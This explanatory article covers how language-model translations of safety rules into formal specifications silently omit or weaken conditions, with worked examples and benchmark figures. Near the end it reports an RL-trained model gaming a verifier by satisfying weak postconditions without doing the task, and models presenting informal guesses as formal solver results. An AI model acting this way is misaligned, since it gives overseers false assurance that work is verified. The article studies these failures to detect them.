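# Detecting omissions and silent weakening in safety specifications translated by AI

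## Formal safety rules and the ways a translation weakens them

A formal specification is a statement in a logic or specification language that defines exactly which behaviours a system may show. Engineers write one when they want a machine to check that a system follows a rule, such as a volume limit on a medical pump, a traffic law for a self-driving car, or a company's conditions for releasing customer files. Such rules usually start out as ordinary prose. Translating them into logic used to take a specialist, but language models can now do it too. In this process, which researchers call autoformalization, a model reads the source rule, meaning the law, policy or requirement as people wrote it, and produces a formal specification.

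A translation mistake does not necessarily trigger an error message. If the model omits or loosens a condition, the result can still be a well-formed specification, and software can provably meet it while doing something the source rule forbids.

### Solvers, verifiers and where people use them

A solver is a program that takes a formula and decides whether anything could make it true. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use the most common type, an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which handles numbers and other structures as well as plain true-or-false statements. Its answer is normally either "satisfiable", with an example, or "unsatisfiable". The solver can compare two formulas by looking for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If the answer is "unsatisfiable", the formulas are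 equivalent. If it is "satisfiable", the example shows where they differ.

A verifier takes a system, often a piece of code, and a formal specification, and tries to prove that the system meets the specification on every possible input. Testing, by contrast, covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Many verifiers break the proof into small logical questions and pass them to a solver.

Many safety rules concern order and time. Engineers write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary logic. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a behaviour as a sequence of moments. Signal temporal logic, or STL, works on measured quantities such as speed or distance. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the red-light rule as a typical LTL case: if the light is red,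 the car must eventually stop before the intersection. It also describes formal versions of German highway rules on following distance and overtaking.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, used a language model to translate 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine into solver formulas. One sample requirement is that an alarm must be active whenever a bolus (a single larger dose) is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL. In logic, this is (bolus active ∧ volume > 400) → alarm active, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then".

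Companies can already buy this sort of translation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a product that translates a customer's policy document into variables and logical rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) mentions HR policies and guidelines for approving financial transactions. A solver then checks a chatbot's answers against the rules.

The newest use is in AI agents, language models that act by calling software tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as a temporal-logic formula over the sequence of actions in an agent's plan, such as a requirement that authentication come before any data access. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into rules in Cedar,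 a language for stating who may do what.

### What a proof leaves out

A verifier checks the code against the formal specification, not the source rule. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a program meant to sort a list. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order, and a verifier will prove that it does. The specification lacks the requirement that the output contain the same items as the input.

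*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a model-written contract with the same flaw. The function should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The code still verifies, although the contract requires only that the result have the minimum length, not that it come from the collection. For a collection holding [1, 2] and [3], the contract permits the answer [9].

Amster and colleagues also reuse CloverBench, a set of textbook programs that includes deliberately faulty pairings of a description with a contract. They kept 182 of the faulty pairings, all of which verify. CloverBench's designers required them to verify, so this result can't be used to estimate how often real translations fail, but it does show that the verifier gives little protection against this kind of fault.

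Other automatic checks can also miss weakened rules. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* uses a deterministic "hard critic" to check each draft policy for correct syntax, agreement with a schema (the list of permitted names and types) and contradictions between rules. A policy that has lost a condition can pass all three checks. Loosening a rule even makes the contradiction check easier to pass, because it may remove a conflict and can never create one.

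Enforcement does not repair the gap either. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's actions when they break rules written in Datalog, a logic language. The paper notes that if the policy omits a required condition, enforcement at run time cannot recover what the policy's author meant, so getting the policy right is a separate duty. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* makes the same distinction between the language model, which translates and may make errors, and the solver, whose result is reliable if the translation is correct.

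Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that there is no independent standard for checking a specification apart from the user, because the intent is in the user's head and every other test is a proxy for it. His example is a request to remove duplicates from a list, which could mean keeping one copy of each repeated number or deleting every number that occurs more than once. A formal statement of either would pass verification.

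When a translation allows something the source rule forbids and still passes the syntax, type and verification checks, it is a silent weakening.

### The records rule

A small example makes it possible to count what a translation loses. Take a company policy: *customer records may leave the company only if the transfer is approved, anonymized and logged, unless a court orders it.* Five statements can each be true or false. S stands for a record being sent out, C for a court order, A for approved, N for anonymized and L for logged. With ¬ for "not", the rule is:

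(S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ N ∧ L)

Five true-or-false statements give 2⁵ = 32 possible states. An if-then formula fails only when its trigger (the part before the arrow) is true and its requirement (the part after) is false. The trigger here is true only when S is true and C is false, which leaves eight combinations of A, N and L. Only one satisfies the requirement, so the rule forbids seven states. It allows the other 25: 16 in which nothing leaves the company, 8 in which a court ordered the transfer, and 1 in which all three conditions hold.

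Even this formula assumes that a court order lifts all three conditions. A lawyer might well say that the company must still log a court-ordered transfer. Under that reading, the rule forbids eleven states. Suppose, though, that the company intends the simpler reading.

One formula entails another if every state that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. A formula F is weaker than a formula G if G entails F but F does not entail G. This means G forbids every state that F forbids, and at least one more. A translation is too weak if it allows some behaviour that the source rule forbids, and too strong if it forbids some behaviour that the source rule allows.

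| Change to the records rule | Resulting formula | States forbidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ N ∧ L) | 7 | faithful |
| "Anonymized" is missing | (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L) | 6 | too weak |
| "A and N" becomes "A or N" | (S ∧ ¬C) → ((A ∨ N) ∧ L) | 5 | too weak |
| The trigger can never occur | false → (A ∧ N ∧ L) | 0 | too weak |
| The court exemption is missing | S → (A ∧ N ∧ L) | 14 | too strong |
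| The arrow runs the wrong way | (A ∧ N ∧ L) → S | 2 | both |

Leaving out N allows one additional state, in which a record goes out approved and logged, but without a court order and with the customer's name still on it. A solver will find this state when searching for a case that the translation allows and the faithful formula forbids. This search requires the faithful formula, which nobody has outside a worked example.

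Writing "or" (∨) instead of "and" allows that state and one more, in which the record is anonymized and logged but nobody approved the transfer. The reversed arrow comes from confusing "only if" with "if". It allows all seven states that the policy forbids, and it forbids two harmless states in which a file is ready to send but nobody sends it.

The number of extra states a translation permits does not measure harm. A translation that permits one extra state may be worse than one that permits four, if that one state occurs often.

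### Omission is not the same as weakening

Leaving out the court exemption doubles the number of forbidden states, from seven to fourteen. This is an omission, like leaving out N, but it strengthens the rule instead of weakening it because the exemption is a condition in the trigger (¬C). Removing a condition from the trigger makes the rule apply more often, whereas removing one from the requirement reduces what the system must do. Adding a condition has the opposite effect in each case.

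Any faulty translation can be described in two separate ways. "Omission" and "commission" describe what happened to the text. An omission leaves something out, while a commission adds something or states it wrongly. "Too weak" and "too strong" describe what happened to the permitted behaviour. All the combinations occur. For example, a commission can weaken a rule by writing "or" for "and", or strengthen it by adding a demand for encryption.

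An omission can also be harmless. Hall and Eiers found that 2 of their 64 dialysis requirements were redundant because the remaining requirements already enforced them. One redundant requirement dealt with the dialysis fluid's conductivity leaving its permitted range, but another requirement already required conductivity to stay between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. A translation could omit the redundant requirement without allowing anything new, as long as it kept the other.

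Whether a formula is more dangerous when it is too weak or too strong depends on its use. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) separates guarantees from assumptions. A checker enforces a guarantee, so violations get through if the formula is too weak. A person or program relies on an assumption without checking it, so the risk is a formula that is too strong and claims more than the source promises. The records rule is a guarantee. If its translation is too strong, the checker will block a court-ordered transfer and somebody will probably complain, whereas a translation that is too weak will let an unlawful transfer through.

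A formula that is too strong is not necessarily cautious, because some rules grant entitlements. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* includes the rule that full-time employees with more than twelve months' service who are not on probation are eligible for parental leave. Dropping the probation clause makes the formula logically stronger, since it now rules out states in which an otherwise eligible employee on probation is ineligible. In practice, it grants leave to people the policy excludes. The harm is small for parental leave, but the same omission in a rule that grants access to a database would create a security hole.

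Two translations may also be incomparable, meaning that neither entails the other. Acar and Goldweber list four formulas that a model might produce for the sentence "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." The weakest accepts any valid credential. A stronger one requires mutual TLS, a protocol in which both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates. The third requires mutual TLS and a signed token for payment operations, while the fourth requires mutual TLS and an approved network address. Neither of these last two implies the other. Whether the credential-only formula is too weak depends on facts outside the sentence, such as whether a payment-card standard applies to the service, so someone has to settle what the source means before anyone can call a translation too weak.

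### Rules that never apply

The fourth formula in the table forbids nothing. Logicians call a rule vacuous if it holds only because its triggering condition never occurs. Hall and Eiers define an if-then requirement as vacuous if its trigger contradicts the background facts about the system. Such a requirement never applies, so every possible system satisfies it.

A rule's condition can become always false by accident. Suppose a developer ties C to a database field called "legal basis" and treats any entry in it as a court order. If the transfer form fills in that field automatically, C is true for every transfer, ¬C is always false, and the records rule never applies. The written formula is still identical to the faithful one, and a verifier will report that the company's software complies.

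The result of the test depends on the neighbouring rules as well as the background facts. In the dialysis requirements, one rule specifies what must happen when venous pressure falls below its lower limit, and another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The alarm rule's trigger is possible when that rule is considered alone, but it can never occur in a state that obeys both rules. Hall and Eiers treat this as something for an engineer to review rather than as a defect, which is reasonable because an alarm exists for cases in which something else has already failed.

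Program contracts can have a closely related defect. A contract consists of a precondition, which specifies the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which specifies what must be true of the output. Wang and colleagues count a contract as vacuous if its precondition is always false, so that it covers no input, or if its postcondition is always true, so that it requires nothing of the output. Every program satisfies both kinds of contract, though only the first kind is vacuous in the narrower sense above. Solvers can test for both defects without the source rule, but these tests don't detect a rule that has been only partly weakened, like the records rule without N.

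### Other ways to lose force

An extra condition in the trigger is probably the hardest change to notice in a formula, because it makes the result look more careful than the original. If the translator writes "if an employee sends a record by email and no court ordered it", every condition after the arrow survives, but the formula no longer covers half of the forbidden states, those in which the record leaves by some other route. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a related failure, in which GPT-4o was given a software requirement with several conditions at different levels and flattened them into prerequisites that all had to hold at once. GPT-4o also left out an "until", so the formula no longer limited a weighted average to the period before certain termination conditions occurred.

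Changing the quantifier "all" to "some" can greatly weaken a rule. If the policy requires every record in a batch to be anonymized but the translation requires only some record to be, a batch with one anonymized record and a thousand identifiable ones satisfies the translation. Amster and colleagues deliberately make this replacement to create faulty test items. Lahiri gives a subtler example, a model-written specification for a function that finds the elements common to two lists. The specification requires everything in the result to occur in both lists and forbids repeats, but it does not require everything that occurs in both lists to appear in the result, so the empty list always satisfies it. Replacing the one-way "if … then" with "if and only if" fixes this.

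Changing a single digit can weaken a numeric rule. If a translation raises the pump's alarm threshold from 400 to 450 mL, the rule allows another 50 mL before the alarm sounds. The difference between "more than" and "at least" is smaller and easier to overlook. Hall and Eiers show three formal readings of a temperature range for dialysis fluid, from 33 to 40 °C. One excludes both end points, one includes both, and one excludes 33 and includes 40. Each is reasonable because the prose does not say whether the end points are included. Thresholds that depend on another condition are at greater risk. When Amrollahi and colleagues ran their translation system on Texas traffic and wildlife law, such thresholds were among the rules it repeatedly failed to handle, and it often dropped the dependency. A speed limit that falls at night would then become one number for all hours, and if that number is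 the daytime limit, the rule is too weak after dark.

A translation can drop a deadline in a similar way. Suppose the company must log each transfer within an hour, and the translation reads □(S → ◇L), which means that whenever a record is sent, a log entry eventually follows. If the system runs indefinitely, no observation could prove a breach, because the entry could still appear later.

*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests for AI agents from rules on payments, health privacy and smart-home devices. It fits every extracted rule to one of two LTL templates, one of which is this same "always, trigger implies eventually outcome". The agents produce finite records of actions, so the outcome must at least occur before the record ends, but the template cannot express a deadline such as an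 hour or a day.

Song and colleagues' other template forbids a sensitive action until some check has taken place. A single check satisfies the formula for the rest of the record, so an agent that obtains one approval and then sends a hundred files complies, unless the formula ties each approval to a particular file. The templates cannot express the difference between one approval for all files and one for each file, but they have people review the extracted rules before use, which may catch such cases.

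A whole rule can also disappear. Before that human review, a program in the same pipeline discards every formula containing a name that the agent's tools do not define. This removes invented names, but if a regulation requires a check that the tools have no name for, and the model writes a name for it anyway, the program discards that rule too.

An added assumption can weaken a rule without changing its formula. Most verification relies on some assumptions about the system's surroundings. Suppose one is A → N, "every approved transfer is anonymized", perhaps taken from the staff handbook. The verifier will then skip every state in which a transfer is approved but not anonymized. This excludes two of the seven forbidden states, and if the handbook is wrong, those two are the ones that will actually occur. AWS warns of a cruder case, in which a rule without an if-part becomes an axiom that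 the solver always takes to be true. If the translation states without conditions that an employee is eligible for parental leave, the solver treats any report of an ineligible employee as impossible.

Cross-references are a weak point, especially in legal text. A section of a statute may use a definition from another section, suspend a duty that appears elsewhere, or attach conditions to a rule in a different chapter. The system of Amrollahi and colleagues formalizes one rule at a time and treats it as self-contained, which they list as a limitation. For example, the rule in the records policy would be too weak if the translation missed a separate clause stating that "customer" includes former customers, and too strong if it missed one exempting the tax authority. Human readers know which clause takes priority, but ordinary logic has no priorities between rules, according to AWS's guidance,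 so an exception has to appear inside the condition of the rule it limits.

### Losses inside definitions

All of the changes so far, except the automatic database field and the added assumptions, leave some trace in the formula or the list of rules. A reader who compares the records policy with (S ∧ ¬C) → (A ∧ L) has a fair chance of noticing that "anonymized" is missing. A loss is harder to notice when it is in the definition of a predicate, the named property that the formula refers to.

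If N is true whenever the system has deleted the name column, the formula still matches the policy exactly and forbids the same seven states out of 32. But the definition changes which real events count as those states, so a file with birth dates and postcodes now counts as anonymized. Narrowing S weakens the rule in the same way. If S covers email but not shared folders, a copy to a shared folder doesn't count as a transfer.

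*SanDRA* (2025), a system for checking the driving decisions of a language model, has a predicate called "keeps safe distance" in its formal traffic rules. The predicate is true if the gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds a threshold. Halving the threshold would not change the text of any traffic rule that uses the predicate, so someone who checked only that text against the traffic code would miss the change.

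Sometimes the definition that a rule needs does not exist. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their translator a fixed vocabulary of close to 200 predicates and found that when the vocabulary lacked a needed concept, the model substituted the nearest one. AWS gives an example in which a student says that late homework is acceptable because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. AWS adds that the product will probably list the phrase about the fake note as untranslated, which gives a careful operator a warning.

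Definitions also matter after the rules are written. The AWS product first translates the policy document into a set of rules. Then, each time somebody asks a question, a model translates the question into values for the variables. The rule on parental leave counts service in months. If the description of that variable does not mention months, the model may record an employee's "2 years" as 2 instead of 24, making the answer wrong even though the formula and the solver are correct.

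In many projects a person writes the vocabulary and a model writes only the rules. In *Doc2Spec*, Xia, He and colleagues (2026) have a language model also derive the predicates from the documentation, then write the specifications in terms of them. They report better precision and recall with this step than without it, and it saves people a good deal of work. But a reviewer who wants to know what such a specification permits has to check the model's predicate definitions as well as its rules, and the formula shows only the rules.

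### "Sound" and "complete"

The standard terms for the two directions of error are "sound" and "complete", but researchers use them in opposite senses. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts nothing that the source forbids, and complete if it accepts everything that the source allows. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. The records rule without N is complete but unsound by the definitions in *Verus-SpecGym*, and sound but incomplete by Lahiri's.

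*SpecRL* (2026) uses "sound" and "complete" in the same direction as Lahiri, but measures the specification against the program rather than against anyone's intent. An exact description of a faulty program therefore counts as both sound and complete.

Papers also use "sound" differently for preconditions. A precondition acts as a trigger, so if it is too narrow, the contract covers fewer inputs and promises less. Wang and colleagues judge the contract as a whole and call it unsound in this case. Agarwal and colleagues judge the precondition by itself and call it sound, because it admits no invalid input, but incomplete. The two groups agree on postconditions. Within a single evaluation, *VeriContest* (2026) calls a precondition sound if it admits no input it should exclude, but a postcondition sound if it accepts correct outputs.

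Acar and Goldweber apply the term "sound" to the language model that judges whether one statement follows from another. They call the model sound if it accepts only inferences that hold. AWS describes its checking step as mathematically sound, but this claim covers only the solver's reasoning and not the translation.

"Too weak" and "too strong" are safer terms if they always describe the whole rule. In the records rule, adding "by email" makes the trigger a stronger formula but leaves the rule too weak.

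## How often models write specifications that are too weak, and why

To count weak specifications, researchers need an independent record of right and wrong behaviour, which programming contests can provide. On the contest site Codeforces, every problem has official tests, and competitors can also submit "hacks", inputs designed to break someone else's solution. Agarwal and colleagues turned 581 Codeforces problems into specification-writing tasks for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. They published the tasks in May 2026 with a testing environment called Verus-SpecGym.

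### Contest problems with hidden tests

In each task, an AI agent reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition. It has 75 minutes and a $2.50 budget, and it can run Verus on its drafts. A Verus specification is a logical statement rather than a program, so it normally can't be run on an example. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that compiles such statements into Rust functions, which return true or false for a given input and output. This lets them test a specification much like code, without an expert's reference answer.

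The hidden tests consist of valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Most of the cases that a specification must reject come from hacks. A hack's input becomes an invalid input if Codeforces refused it as illegal, and the attacked program's answer becomes a wrong output if it was incorrect.

| Test | The specification should | A failure makes the contract | Passed by GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
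|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | accept | too weak | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| Invalid input | reject | too strong | 82.6% | 90.9% |
| Right output | accept | too strong | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Wrong output | reject | too weak | 76.6% | 89.1% |

The percentages are averages over all tasks. "Too weak" and "too strong" again describe the whole contract, so a precondition that accepts invalid inputs makes the contract too strong. For example, one problem statement guarantees that some point lies in all but at most one of the given rectangles, and both models in the table omitted this guarantee from the precondition. A correct program that relies on the guarantee would then fail to verify, which wastes an engineer's time but does not let an incorrect program pass.

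A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-source models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%.

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 57.8%, but it would have scored 76.6% if the tests had covered only what a specification must accept. In the roughly 109 tasks that make up the difference, its specification accepted everything it should but also something it should not. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.4% to 77.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (58.7% to 51.1%). Not all of these specifications are too weak, because the added tests include invalid inputs as well as wrong outputs. But GPT-5.3-Codex did worst on the wrong outputs, so weakness probably explains more of its drop than excess strength does.

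The weak specifications tend to look reasonable. One problem requires pairs of numbers with no common divisor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows the pair 3 and 6. Another problem requires four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare these ratios but never used it, so its postcondition accepts any rectangle the sticks can form. For the same problem, Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal numbers. Given sticks of length 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000, its specification accepts an answer that uses two sticks of length 12, although none was supplied, or four sticks of length zero.

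GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 245 incorrect specifications. Of these, 54 did not compile, so anyone using them would have noticed. The other 191 were among the 527 specifications that compiled, so more than a third of those that looked usable were too weak, too strong, or both. The real share may be higher, because a specification can pass a finite set of tests and still be wrong.

Misunderstanding the problem does not explain most of these errors. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write ordinary Python programs for 187 of the problems it had specified incorrectly, choosing problems with one right output for each input. It solved 153 of them, or 82%. Specifications are probably harder because they have to rule out every wrong answer, whereas a program only has to produce a right one. For example, a program can find the best rectangle by trying them all, but a specification has to state that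 no other rectangle is better.

Results on individual tasks also varied from run to run. GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the full set three times and succeeded on 56 to 58% of tasks each time, but it succeeded on only 35% of tasks in all three attempts and on 76% in at least one. Someone formalizing a company policy could also generate several specifications, but would have no hidden tests to identify the good one and would have to choose by other means.

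One such means is to ask the model to judge the result. GPT-5.3-Codex, judging its own compiled specifications, approved 49 of the 191 incorrect ones and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also made both kinds of error when Amster and colleagues showed it a description and a contract together, disputing 20% of the faithful contracts and missing a quarter of the faults that came from altering the description.

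Newer models have not removed the problem. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked eight models to match phrases in mathematical texts with their formal counterparts and to label each match as faithful or not. The best, GPT-6 Astra, reached 47.8% on F1, a score that combines the share of real defects found with the share of reported defects that are real. It found every defect in only 4.5% of the items that had two or more. Locating every defect is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, so these figures don't contradict the better ones above. They do suggest that fixing every fault a judge lists is poor evidence that none remain.

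### An audit of verified programs

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) examined specifications after language models had written programs from them, whereas contest tests measure specifications before anyone uses them. "Vericoding" is their name for having a language model write a program, with a proof, from a formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, many of which language models had translated from another formal language or from ordinary documentation. They then inspected by hand five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source, at most about 125 programs.

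Roughly 9% of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The programs were valid and the proofs were sound, but the tasks were no longer the intended ones. Some of the weakness was already in the original human-written specifications, which did not capture their own descriptions. Some came from lossy translation, including Verus specifications for arithmetic on large numbers that no longer matched their Dafny originals. Bursuc and colleagues had already used a language model to compare each translation with its source, but that check missed these faults.

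The 9% probably overstates how common weak specifications are in the whole collection, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy and so more likely to appear among the successes. For example, Bursuc and colleagues reported one group of Lean tasks separately because its specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions. At least one model solved 41.8% of that group, against 26.8% of the other Lean tasks, although the groups may also differ in other ways. The share among successes is still the relevant figure for someone who receives a verified program, because failed programs never reach them.

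### Engineering requirements

Contest problems are unusually precise. Real requirements are longer, leave more open to interpretation and often depend on timing. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report that models get the syntax right far more often than the meaning. Leading models write temporal-logic formulas with valid syntax more than 90% of the time. In one benchmark that translates descriptions into PDDL, a language for stating planning problems, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

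These numbers need some caution because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and planning problems differ from safety rules. The benchmark tests whether two descriptions are equivalent, so it doesn't distinguish translations that are too weak from those that are too strong. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* tested GPT-4o on translating 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into LTL without examples. Only 49 of the formulas (44%) had the right meaning, even though GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic statements in the requirements, such as "the inertial navigation mode is valid". The errors were mostly in how it combined those statements. A reviewer who only checked that each noun and condition was present would have found very little missing.

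Whether an omission makes a specification too strong or too weak depends on which temporal operator the model leaves out. One aerospace requirement says that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four kinds of navigation computation. The researchers read this as "eventually", but GPT-4o left out the operator ◇, so its formula is too strong and requires the output to be set at once. Leaving out □ ("always") makes the rule too weak, because an LTL formula without it constrains only the first moment of a run.

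The "unless" requirement, where GPT-4o's translation dropped an "until", shows how much these counts depend on the reference formula. It requires the system to average the angles from two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. GPT-4o's formula is weaker than the reference. But the reference uses LTL's standard "until", which also requires one of the two events to happen eventually, and the English sentence does not. Part of the weakness that *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* finds in this example therefore comes from its reference being stricter than the English.

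The same researchers got much better results with Req2LTL, a system in which a language model breaks the requirement into a tree of conditions and time scopes, and an ordinary program assembles the formula from the tree. Req2LTL translated 88.4% of the aerospace requirements correctly, which supports their view that composition is the hard part.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 requirements from public documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, giving 450 formulas. On a single attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83% of the time and GPT 5-mini, the weakest model, was right 63% of the time. The requirements differ from the aerospace set, and the prompt included two worked examples, so the improvement over GPT-4o's 44% can't be attributed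 to better models alone.

The most common error in this study, with 32 cases, was missing logic, where a phrase of the requirement had no counterpart in the formula. Poorly formed basic statements were next, with 29 cases. In 23 cases the formula was too weak, because it could be true while the system violated the requirement. In 7 cases the formula implied something the requirement did not, which would make it too strong. The 32 omissions and another 18 cases of missing time operators could each have made a formula too weak or too strong, so the true number of weak formulas is probably above 23.

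Two short requirements caused a large share of the errors. One allows a manual override except under two named conditions. The models often wrote only that the override is permitted if neither condition holds, which leaves out the prohibition. When either condition holds, the formula's trigger is false, so the formula allows anything, including the override. Only 17% of the attempts were right. The other requirement allows only the person who started a call to talk, while everyone else may only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners but not both, and 27% were right. By contrast, every model was right on every attempt at a longer requirement about retrying a failed connection, apparently because its wording follows the "if … then … until" pattern of the logic. Words such as "only" and "except" are therefore a better warning sign than length.

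### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Legal text adds a difficulty that better translation can't remove, because some of what a contract means is not written in it. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using a public collection of non-disclosure agreements. Each item pairs a passage with a claim and is labelled according to whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. The original labels reflect how people ordinarily read contracts. The researchers relabelled several hundred items under a strict rule that a passage supports a claim only if the claim must be true whenever the passage is.

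The strict rule moved 89 items into "neutral" and only 18 out of it. In one item, the passage lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed", and the claim is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. The claim follows only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, though most readers would accept it anyway. A word-for-word formalization of the passage would not forbid a use the parties believed they had ruled out.

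Five models then translated the passages and claims into logic, with instructions to write out the assumptions that the contract relies on. The solver Z3 checked which claims followed. For all five models, Z3 failed to derive supported claims more often than it derived unsupported ones. With DeepSeek-V3.2, 21.5% of all items were supported claims that came out as neutral, and 1.1% were neutral claims that came out as supported. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were closer, at 14.9% and 12.6%.

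When a supported claim comes out as neutral, the formal passage usually lacks something the argument needs, although a mismatch between the names in the passage and the claim can also cause this. Such a formalization would be too weak if a company enforced it as a rule. The models also added conditions. For a clause that only requires a party to return materials on request, one translation added permissions, return duties and provisions that survive the end of the agreement, none of which appear in the clause. The formal contract then contains commitments that the real one doesn't, which is dangerous for anyone who relies on the formal version.

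Models can also hide a missing assumption when they read their own formulas. The researchers asked each model to classify claims from its formulas as the solver Z3 would. All five sometimes reported that a claim was supported or contradicted when Z3 returned "neutral" for the same formulas, and the lowest rate for any model was 15.3%. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues conclude that the models were reasoning informally and presenting the answer as a formal result. A model asked whether its formula covers a case may therefore answer "yes" because it has supplied the missing condition itself.

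The right translation isn't always clear. Two annotators with the same guidelines agreed on 81% of the items, and most of their disagreements were over whether a passage supported a claim or was neutral. *Know Your Limits* argues in its conference abstract that the lack of a clear boundary between a valid inference and an unjustified assumption is the central difficulty, more than hallucination. On that view, some silent weakenings occur where nobody had decided how much the source rule was meant to include.

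### Keeping whatever the verifier accepts

Misreadings alone would produce errors in both directions. Several common ways of building and training these systems favour weak specifications in particular.

The simplest way to end up with specifications that are too weak is to generate candidates and keep those that pass verification. If formula F is weaker than formula G, F will pass whenever G does, unless the prover runs out of time, and it may also pass when G fails. This selection therefore favors weaker formulas, even if the model that generates them does not.

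The records rule shows how a repair loop can make this worse. If the company's software approves and logs every transfer but fails to anonymize scanned documents, the verifier reports that it cannot prove N in the faithful formula. An engineer could fix the software, but an automatic loop that is allowed to edit only the specification can make the proof succeed by deleting N, and nothing in the verifier's feedback discourages this.

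*SpecGen* (2024) describes a tool of this general kind. It asks a language model for a program's specification, sends back the verifier's error messages if the specification fails, and repeats until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out. If none is accepted, it makes small changes to the failed drafts and selects the variants most likely to pass. AutoSpec, a tool for C programs, also uses a verifier to filter candidate specifications. In their comparison of earlier work, Agarwal and colleagues place both tools among those whose evaluations do not test whether a specification matches its intended meaning.

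This is partly justified in SpecGen, because its task is to describe an existing program. If the program is right, a specification that contradicts it must be wrong. The method becomes unsafe when someone uses it to check a program against a rule, because a failed proof may then be the first sign that the program breaks the rule.

Later tools try to strengthen weak specifications. *SpecAgent* (2026) adds a critique step to the usual loop of generation and repair, so that the system also revises specifications that verify but are incomplete. It reports more complete specifications while keeping precision high.

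Training can build the same preference into the model. *SpecRL* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and learns from a numerical reward. A vacuous contract that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, so the model may learn to write vacuous contracts. *SpecRL* gives vacuous contracts a reward of zero, and does the same if the model changes the program or adds an unproved assumption. A specification that has lost one of its three conditions is not vacuous and would not receive this penalty, which is one reason for *SpecRL* to reward completeness as well.

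Models trained against a verifier can also exploit weak specifications. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write Dafny programs with a reward based partly on whether the verifier accepted them. When a postcondition was too weak, the model wrote a program that satisfied it without doing the intended task. In a problem about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model just called that function. The verifier was correct to accept these programs, because they met the specifications it was given. A weakness that an ordinary programmer might never run into is therefore likely to matter more when a model trained to pass the verifier writes the code.

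### Examples that show only what to accept

The feedback in Verus-SpecGym is also one-sided. Agents receive three sample tests for each problem, all of them cases that the specification must accept, so a specification that accepts everything passes all three. A failed sample shows the agent that its specification is too strict and gives it a reason to loosen it, but no sample can show that the specification is too loose. The agents did have written guidance on both kinds of error, so they knew that the hidden tests would include cases to reject. GPT-5.3-Codex fell much further than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the guidance evidently helped some models more than others.

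Companies could easily recreate this imbalance. If the firm with the records policy tested its formal rule against last year's transfers, and nearly all of them were lawful, it would learn whether the rule blocks legitimate work but almost nothing about whether the rule stops an unlawful transfer.

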